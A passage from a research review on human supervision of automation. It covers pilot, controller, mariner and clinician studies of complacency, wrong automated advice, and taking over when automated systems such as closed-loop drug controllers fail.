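On this account, results from the simpler task apply better to a slow plant. An operator who controls the tank's level by hand has to keep opening the inlet valve wider after a pipe cracks, which is a strong clue. The valve also needs attention only now and then. An operator controlling 20 levels by hand would be more like the pilot.

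Rouse's explanation fits both results, but he proposed it after the experiments, which also differed in participants, equipment and faults. Ephrath and Curry found that detection time did not rise steadily with workload. They concluded that the pilots' role affected detection independently of workload.

Wickens and Kessel (1980) then added a side task. When people monitored the automation, mental arithmetic made them worse at detecting failures, but a second steering task did not. When they controlled the system by hand, only the second steering task made them worse. This complicates the proposal to give licensed crews a side job in a failure experiment, because the choice of job could decide whether the monitoring crews or the manual crews look better. Answering the telephone would probably handicap the monitoring crews more, and adjusting a second valve might do the reverse.

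### Complacency in flight-like tasks

The main evidence on complacency began with a flight simulation, and the finding then spread from aviation to process control. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, credit Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) with the first experimental demonstration. In the 1993 study, non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine instruments and sometimes missed a fault. Participants detected over 70% of faults when they monitored the instruments themselves, but substantially fewer when the automation did so and they had the other two tasks. The drop disappeared when their only task was to supervise the automation.

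In 1996, Parasuraman and three co-authors measured a drop in fault detection under automation. According to Gawron, students detected 70% of engine faults without automation and less than 40% with it, while pilots detected less than 60% with automation. Pilots may therefore be less complacent than students, or they may be better at reading engine instruments. Only the pilots' detection rate without automation could distinguish these explanations.

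This fits Endsley's point about the Halden crews, who had no competing task. But an operator with no other task can still be distracted. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots reported their thoughts during an approach. When more was automated and they had nothing to do, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

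People differ in how they react to unreliable automation. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes experiments by Riley in which people chose whether to use automation while they sorted characters into letters and numbers and kept a marker on target. Students did not use the automation less after it failed, and a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure. AutoCAMS students, by contrast, checked more carefully after a single wrong diagnosis. The tasks differ in what a careful person can do. AutoCAMS students could keep using the aid and check its advice, so continued use was not a sign of carelessness.

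Prinzel and colleagues (2001) measured attitudes to automation in 40 students before a flight-like task. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring and steering. This is another reason to balance trust across groups.

### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested an aid for handling ice on the aircraft on 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed the icing condition, and the third had a command display that showed what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, and the aid was sometimes wrong.

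Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. This matches the pattern of commission errors in AutoCAMS, here among people with real flying experience. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, so the result includes pilots who had already seen the aid fail and may understate how badly they handle the first wrong message.

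The difference between the displays was less expected, because in AutoCAMS the aid that recommended actions misled about as many students as the one that only named the fault. Those two aids may have differed less than they seemed to. Each AutoCAMS fault had a matching repair, so a student who accepted the diagnosis already knew what to order. The icing status display left more of the decision to the pilot. Time pressure may also have made pilots more willing to obey a command.

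Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) found a similar difference in shipping. In an experiment that Gawron reviewed, 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems. Some had software that diagnosed the fault by itself, and others had software that first made them enter values from the affected subsystems. Both programs gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic one. After losing the software, those who had entered the values solved problems in a more structured way.

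People may stay more attentive when they enter values into a diagnosis than when they keep logs, a method Bainbridge doubted, because they see what each value contributes. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays over command displays wherever an aid can be wrong, and named process control as one such field. The AutoCAMS results give that recommendation little support, although the groups of 14 may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

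### Controllers who have to catch a missed conflict

Air traffic control is well suited to testing the routine-failure trade-off because researchers can count the conflicts people miss and time how quickly they resolve the rest. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students on a simulated radar screen. For half of them, the software highlighted all pairs of aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student decided which would come too close. For the other half, the software automatically moved one aircraft in each conflicting pair up 1,000 feet. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

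Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (p < 0.01), but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in 12 seconds, a third of the 5-mile separation the students had to maintain. The same delay would hardly matter on the leaking tank, where the operator has five minutes after the alarm.

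The delay was 0.46 standard deviations, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.74. The AutoCAMS aid that acted worsened gas control by about 0.7 standard deviations, so the two effects could be equally large, though they concern different skills. Both experiments found more harm from automation that analyses a situation and acts on it than from automation that only analyses it.

No group worked by hand during the test sessions, so the experiment cannot show whether the highlighting software also slowed people down. Because the automation missed one conflict in five, the experiment also provides little evidence about the first-failure effect.

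Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how busy, tired, trusting and engaged they felt, hoping to predict who would respond poorly. In the same laboratory's earlier study of the more automated version, students took over more slowly when their trust rose. This time trust did not predict speed, and a rise in workload predicted more missed conflicts. The two groups of 102 students were alike in age and sex and did nearly the same task. Because the predictors changed between two such similar groups, they are not yet a sound basis for deciding when a plant's automation should hand work back to its operators. Griffiths and colleagues call for tests with experts and more realistic simulators.

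Evidence from working controllers is consistent with the students' results but weaker. Gouraud and colleagues cite work in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. They also cite Metzger and Parasuraman's finding that people look at the raw information less often when they have an automated aid. But in Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with 20 controllers, which Endsley reexamined, the harm from an unreliable aid was not significant. That harm therefore remains unproven for working controllers.

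### Sudden and hidden faults in the cockpit

The gap between slow and sudden events, which Beare and colleagues found in plants but not in the plant simulator, is large in flight simulators. Beringer and Harris (1997) gave 24 pilots four malfunctions, and Gawron reports the range of times they took to respond to or recognize each one:

| Malfunction | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot rolls the aircraft rapidly | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
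| The pitch control runs away downwards | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| The autopilot changes pitch by 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| The instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifts slowly | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

Part of the delay occurs because a slow drift takes time to become visible. But the spread between pilots also grows, from under four seconds to over four minutes, which matters more for safety. In an earlier study by Vreuls and colleagues (1968), pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the wrong way. An autopilot that stops controlling may leave an aircraft on course for a while, much as a frozen level controller does no harm until the pump speeds up.

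These results support grouping automation failures by visibility as well as by mechanism. They also suggest that a simulator can show how hard slow faults are to catch if the experimenter picks faults that give almost no sign at first.

One cockpit experiment staged a fault much like the leaking tank. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) had 20 active Airbus A330 pilots fly a simulated flight over the Atlantic in crews of two. Two computers normally manage the aircraft's fuel. One was out of service before departure, and the other failed during the flight. Fuel was also leaking at 1.5 kilograms per second. The researchers told the pilots only that they were taking part in an "observation study".

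When each crew had settled on an airport to divert to, the researchers calculated how much fuel would be left on landing:

| | Best crew | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on landing | 4,470 kg | None, with a shortfall of 500 kg |
| Share of the fuel that could leak that did leak | 41% | 94% |
| Extra distance flown, compared with the nearest suitable airport | 6% | 49% |

Some pilots waited for further warnings or expected the failed automation to go on supporting them. Others worked through checklists, believing these would solve the problem, but this changed the state of the fuel system and made the leak harder to find. This "checklist bias" was more common among pilots with less experience of the A330, although all the pilots had the same qualification for the aircraft. It is worth testing in nuclear control rooms, where crews follow written procedures even more closely.

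The experiment shows that professionals can behave complacently during a fault that resembles one in a process plant. It doesn't show that automation caused the complacency, because no crew faced the same leak with the fuel system working or with manual fuel management throughout. Mohrmann and colleagues identified good and bad habits by ranking the ten crews and looking for behaviour that changed with rank. With so few crews, some habits will match the ranking by chance.

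### A drifting compass on a ship's bridge

Chan (2024), in *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, ran two experiments at a marine college in north-east England. In the first, 50 people, from new cadets to second officers, took three 20-minute watches alone on a simulated bridge, with the autopilot on and paperwork to do. In one watch, the rudder moved off centre and the ship began to turn. In another, the gyrocompass, which tells the autopilot which way the ship is heading, drifted by 3 degrees per minute. The third had only fire alarms.

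| Fault | Noticed before the off-course alarm | Noticed after it | Never reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| Gyrocompass | 8 | 7 | 35 |

Half of the second officers and half of the third officers missed the compass fault. Chan concluded that people recognize mechanical faults much better than automation faults and attributed the difference to complacency.

The two faults also gave participants different clues. With the rudder fault, the turn indicator froze, but the radar and the heading display showed the ship turning. With the compass fault, the radar and the heading display still showed the ship on course, because they relied on the drifting compass. Participants could discover the turn from the movement of other ships, the clouds or the clicking of a separate magnetic compass, or by switching to the backup gyrocompass. The compass fault is therefore similar to the stuck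 level sensor on the tank. The autopilot was on in both watches, so the comparison shows how much losing a reliable reading matters, but not how much automation harms performance compared with steering by hand.

Thirty-five people did nothing even after an alarm went off about four minutes before the end of the watch. Some might have investigated it given more time, and Chan extended the next exercise to 30 minutes.

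That exercise had 60 participants, all with at least 12 months of sea time, and a compass that drifted by only 1 degree per minute. Beforehand, half watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, and the other half watched one about the autopilot, the electronic chart and radar. Of the 30 who learned about human error, 15 noticed the fault, compared with 3 of the 30 who learned about the equipment (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.002). Only three of the 60 completed the diagnosis correctly.

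This seems to contradict the AutoCAMS experiments, in which a warning did little to prevent errors, but the officers and cadets may have been expecting a failure. They watched the video just before a half-hour session, and it in effect told them that the study was about trusting automation too much. Nobody tested whether the benefit lasted until the next watch.

The experiment also had no group without a video. In the first experiment, where participants watched no video, 30% noticed a compass drift, between the two groups' 50% and 10%. The video about equipment may therefore have made people more confident in the autopilot, although the drift rate, the length of the watch and the participants differed between the experiments.

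Chan also asked the 60 participants about their ship's speed, heading and surrounding traffic. Those who had missed the drift scored slightly better than those who had noticed it, though the difference was not significant. Like the operator of the leaking tank, participants could know many facts about the situation and still miss the problem.

### Training for failures that nobody has practised

In the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not prepare students for another. The equivalent question for pilots is whether practice should teach a procedure for each fault or a general way of solving problems. *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) tested this with 20 private pilots in a full-motion simulator at Delft University of Technology.

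All the pilots practised with the same five failures, such as a blocked airspeed sensor. Half learned the correct procedure in advance. The other half first had to work out what was wrong, using a general strategy: notice that the autopilot is behaving oddly, find the faulty sensor or system, identify what else it affects, and switch to another source of information or a simpler autopilot mode. They found the preferred solution by themselves 42% of the time, and then heard the answer and practised it.

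In the test, the pilots faced four new failures and two they had practised. On the new failures, pilots trained in problem solving responded somewhat faster and kept more of the automation in use. On the practised failures, pilots trained in procedures did somewhat better. The differences were about half a standard deviation, and none was significant.

This pattern would make sense, since learning a procedure prepares people for one fault and learning to diagnose prepares them for others. But with ten pilots in each group, the experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would have needed about 64 pilots per group for an 80% chance.

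The pilots also had a different goal from the AutoCAMS students. Van Leeuwen asked them to keep using whatever automation still worked, whereas the students lost their aid completely and had to do everything by hand. Many plant failures are partial too. When a level sensor sticks, the operator can control the level by hand and leave the rest of the plant on automatic, but must first work out which other functions use the same reading. The Delft training is therefore worth trying on a simulated plant, with groups large enough to show whether it works.

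## How far the findings hold in medicine

Some medical work closely resembles process control. A machine measures a patient's blood pressure, blood sugar or depth of anaesthesia and adjusts a drug to keep it near a target, while a clinician supervises and takes over if the machine fails. Other medical automation, such as software that suggests how suspicious a mammogram looks, only gives advice. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice, but have hardly tested how clinicians take over from a failed machine.

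### A blood-pressure loop and how it fails

Patients in shock often receive norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and so raises blood pressure. Usually a nurse reads the monitor and changes the rate of the infusion pump. In a closed-loop system, a computer does this. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, describe a controller that sets the rate from the error, meaning the gap between the target and the measured pressure:

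rate = Kp × error + Ki × error added up over time + Kd × rate of change of the error

The Kp term responds to the current gap between the target and measured pressure. The Ki term grows while the gap lasts, so a patient who responds weakly gets more of the drug. The Kd term reduces the rate when the gap is closing quickly, to avoid overshooting. Sriram and colleagues set the constants in their computer simulation to 0.3, 0.014 and 0.01. If the target is 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and the pressure has been steady at 60 for 20 seconds, the rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.014 × 10 × 20 = 5.8 units.

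The same controller can go wrong in several ways:

| What goes wrong | What the controller does | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| The reading sticks at 60 | Adds 8.4 units every minute up to its limit, whatever the real pressure | Low pressure and a rising dose |
| The reading sticks at 70 | Stops responding to the patient | Normal pressure and a steady dose |
| The pressure sensor slips 10 cm too low and reads about 7 mmHg too high | Cuts the dose until the display shows 70 and the real pressure is 63 | Normal pressure and a slightly lower dose |
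| The patient bleeds | Raises the dose to hold the pressure at 70 | Normal pressure and a rising dose |
| The pump stops receiving commands | Calculates higher doses that never reach the patient | Falling pressure and a rising calculated dose |

The bleeding patient is the medical version of the leaking tank.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that clinicians have tried. Finger cuffs, which measure blood pressure without a needle, lose accuracy when blood vessels narrow, which is the effect vasopressors are given to produce. Clinicians had to interrupt one early system in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when patients shivered. In two studies, the link between controller and pump failed. More complex controllers did not always perform better. One that also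 reacted to the trend in blood pressure typically strayed 13.1% from its target, compared with 9.5% for the simpler version.

In major surgery and intensive care, blood pressure was too low less than 2% of the time under automatic control and 12% to 26% of the time under manual control. This supports the first half of the routine-failure trade-off, that automation improves routine performance. The second half is that people perform worse when the automation fails. This could happen with norepinephrine because a change in the infusion takes three to five minutes to act, so a clinician who is out of practice could easily raise the dose again before the last increase has worked.

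### Who has tested the takeover

Simulator experiments in which clinicians must notice a failed loop and take over seem very rare. Felippe and colleagues report that studies often describe takeover delays without measuring them, and ask researchers to publish how often clinicians override a system, why, and how quickly they answer its alarms.

The closest existing experiments do not test whether clinicians can take over when automation fails. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system* used a simulated patient to test a program that gives fluid during heavy bleeding. The researchers compared the program with 20 practising anaesthetists and, in a separate phase, fed it noisy readings. The anaesthetists did not supervise the program, and nobody had to step in when the readings were noisy. In *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*, 20 critical-care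 nurses worked through 12 simulated scenarios, half with a software agent and half with the usual manual protocol. The researchers measured errors, speed, workload, trust and usability, but these measures do not show how nurses cope when the agent is wrong.

Designers are aware of the problem. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* mentions the concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* proposes that a system should alert the clinician when the patient does not respond as expected, as a good autopilot alerts a pilot. Such an alert would help with the disconnected pump but not with the slipped sensor, where the displayed pressure still responds as expected.

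*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes the nearest experiment on people, which involved advice about the same kind of drug. In a simulated ward, thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each examined six mannequin patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for the next hour, then saw doses that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these doses themselves and made them far too high or too low for two of the six patients. Each doctor then said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the doses automatically.

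The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which gives 0.85 on the sensitivity score used earlier for situation awareness. If asking a senior colleague also counts as a catch, they caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more often at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin. By contrast, the AutoCAMS students who caught a wrong diagnosis had spent longer on the raw readings. An experimenter playing a nurse also tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose, so a colleague can talk a doctor out of a correct decision as well as help catch an error.

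These results probably overstate how well doctors would perform in practice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors who piloted the six cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so the errors were fairly obvious. The doctors in the study also had time to think, because no patient's blood pressure fell while they decided.

### A surgical drill that stops itself

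The Berlin laboratory that ran the AutoCAMS experiments worked with surgeons in Leipzig on automation that acts directly on a surgical drill. In a mastoidectomy, a surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. Older navigation systems only display an instrument's position. The system in this experiment had a higher degree of automation. It tracked the drill with a camera and stopped it at the edge of a safe area marked beforehand.

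Fourteen medical students and new doctors, none of whom had done the operation before, practised twice by hand on an artificial skull. Each then operated once with the system and once without it, in balanced order.

| | By hand | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Time taken | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload rating (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration rating (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
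| Response to a sound during the operation | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Questions on the patient's anatomy, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

Expert ratings of the finished work did not differ between conditions. The main claimed benefit is fewer injuries, but the difference between three injuries and none is not statistically significant (exact test, p = 0.25), and fourteen operations without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to 19%. Firmer evidence comes from a surgeon who rated the results without knowing the condition and judged complications less likely with the system (p < 0.03).

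The extra time and frustration came mostly from false stops. When the camera lost sight of the drill, the drill stopped, and the participant had to look up from the microscope to find out why. Even so, heart rate rose less with the system than without it. Ratings and physiological measures thus gave opposite results, as they did among the students and operators at the NRC's test facility.

The experimenters also interrupted each operation to test situation awareness. Only one of the four measures, the anatomy questions, showed a loss. The published test is one-sided (p < 0.05), and the two-sided p is about 0.09. This is weak evidence that the system reduced awareness.

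Wickens and colleagues use surgical navigation to illustrate the routine-failure trade-off, but in the experiment they cite, participants were slower and reported more workload with the navigation system. The system never failed dangerously by letting the drill run into a nerve, so the experiment did not test the harm that the trade-off predicts.

Seven experienced surgeons later did the same simulated operation. With the system, they achieved better results with less physiological effort, but again took longer.

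A second experiment tested whether learning with the system prevents people from learning to do without it. Twenty-one medical students operated by hand, practised five times either with the system (11 students) or by hand (10), and then operated by hand again. Both groups became faster, reported less workload and injured nothing in the final test. The researchers found no significant evidence that the system had held anyone back, and argued that the differences between the groups were too small for the lack of significance to be due to the small sample. But this argument doesn't hold for surgical quality, where the difference between the groups' changes was large by the usual convention (eta-squared 0.14), though not significant. With groups this small, a difference had to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

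The result still helps to explain the AutoCAMS findings. People who used the AutoCAMS aid that took over the manual work later controlled the gas less well. The surgical system left all the drilling to the students and only blocked their mistakes, so they got as much manual practice as the others. Manual skill may depend more on whether a system replaces the movements people need to practise than on its formal degree of automation.

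### Reading images with an aid that can be wrong

A radiologist reading a mammogram has no process to control by hand, and the image stays the same however long the decision takes. Wrong software advice therefore tests whether people check the evidence before they accept an answer, as the wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS does, but not whether they can take over from the automation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

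| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is better evidence about professionals than process-control studies provide, because the radiologists were doing their own job and the experiment covered three levels of experience. But the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have read the same images without the aid. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group would average 71% correct, so the aid lowered their overall accuracy only if they would have scored above 71% without it.

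The wrong advice in AutoCAMS plainly contradicted the readings, while a mammogram often allows more than one defensible rating. A radiologist who defers to the software on a borderline image may be acting reasonably. This ambiguity may be why the radiologists resisted wrong advice much less well than the intensive-care doctors, who saw gross dosing errors.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered once alone and again after seeing a language model's output. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimated odds ratio was 46, with a 95% interval from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is practically unknown. An unchanged answer can also mean that the doctor rightly ignored the model.

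### Working without the aid after getting used to it

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to a return-to-manual test. In this procedure, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel, and software can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced such software, looking only at examinations done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). If patients are treated as independent, this difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

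These doctors had years of established skill and used the aid in their normal work, so the finding is more relevant to Bainbridge's worry than results from a two-hour student experiment. It is weaker evidence of cause, because nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all compared with 795, so the doctors may have been hurried. The patients may have differed too. The study also included only 19 doctors, although it had 1,443 patients.

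Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively when none appear, which is complacency carried over from one examination to the next. A randomized trial could distinguish between these explanations by having some doctors work without the software for several months, then testing everyone without it and recording where they look.

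### What a simulated patient lacks

Engineers can compare a full-scope simulator with its plant's records, but a patient simulator usually doesn't represent a specific person. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* notes that closed-loop devices have to cope with differences between patients and with changes in the same patient over time. A mannequin's blood pressure has no single correct value to be compared with, so there is no equivalent of the nuclear standard's 1% tolerance for it.

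When Sriram and colleagues tested a blood-pressure controller in a computer model, 95% of simulated runs were within 5 mmHg of the target after about five simulated minutes. When the same type of controller gave norepinephrine to anaesthetized pigs, their pressure was within that range only 57% of the time. The pigs were undergoing surgery, which explains some of the gap, but patients who need the drug are often undergoing surgery too.

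The fluid-controller researchers faced a related problem because they used one patient database to design both the controller and part of the simulator that tested it. They acknowledged that if the data were wrong, the controller could still perform well in the simulation. Adding noise to the readings tests whether the controller tolerates bad signals, but not whether the model represents patients accurately.

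In a takeover experiment, the patient model also determines how much time the clinician has. Suppose a pump stops delivering a drug that raises blood pressure, and the drug's effect halves every two minutes. The alarm sounds at 60 mmHg, and harm begins at 55. If the patient's pressure is 70 with the drug and would be 50 without it, the clinician has two minutes after the alarm. If it would fall to 40 without the drug, the clinician has only 50 seconds. Both patients are plausible, so an experimenter who reports that "most clinicians recovered in time" has to specify which one was simulated.

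Simulations with mannequins reproduce the room, the equipment and the colleagues, and the nurse's influence on two doctors would not have shown up in a computer task. But the task can still be unfamiliar. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and leave the exact dose to the nurse, whereas the sepsis experiment had them prescribe the dose themselves.

### What medicine has tested and what it assumes

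| Finding from process control | Evidence in medicine |
|---|---|
| People act on wrong automated advice | Tested with radiologists and intensive-care doctors; both did so, at very different rates |
| Automation that does the work weakens manual performance afterwards | No clear harm in one small surgical experiment; a possible harm in observational data on colonoscopy |
| More automation reduces situation awareness | Weak support from one of four measures in simulated surgery |
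| People handle the first failure worst | Assumed; the experiments above averaged over several wrong suggestions |
| People take over less well from a more automated system | Assumed for closed-loop devices |
| Experiencing failures in training makes people check more | Assumed; none of these experiments compared training with and without failures |

The assumption about takeovers from closed-loop devices carries the most risk, because developers are already testing these devices on patients. The assumption would also be fairly easy to test. In a simulated operation, the pressure sensor could slip 10 cm while the anaesthetist is busy with something else. Half the participants would supervise a closed-loop device and half would adjust the drug by hand. Both groups would see the same false reading and could check it with an ordinary arm cuff. At the failure rates assumed earlier for nuclear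 crews, the experiment would need about 64 anaesthetists. The intensive-care study recruited 38 doctors, so two or three hospitals could probably run the experiment together.
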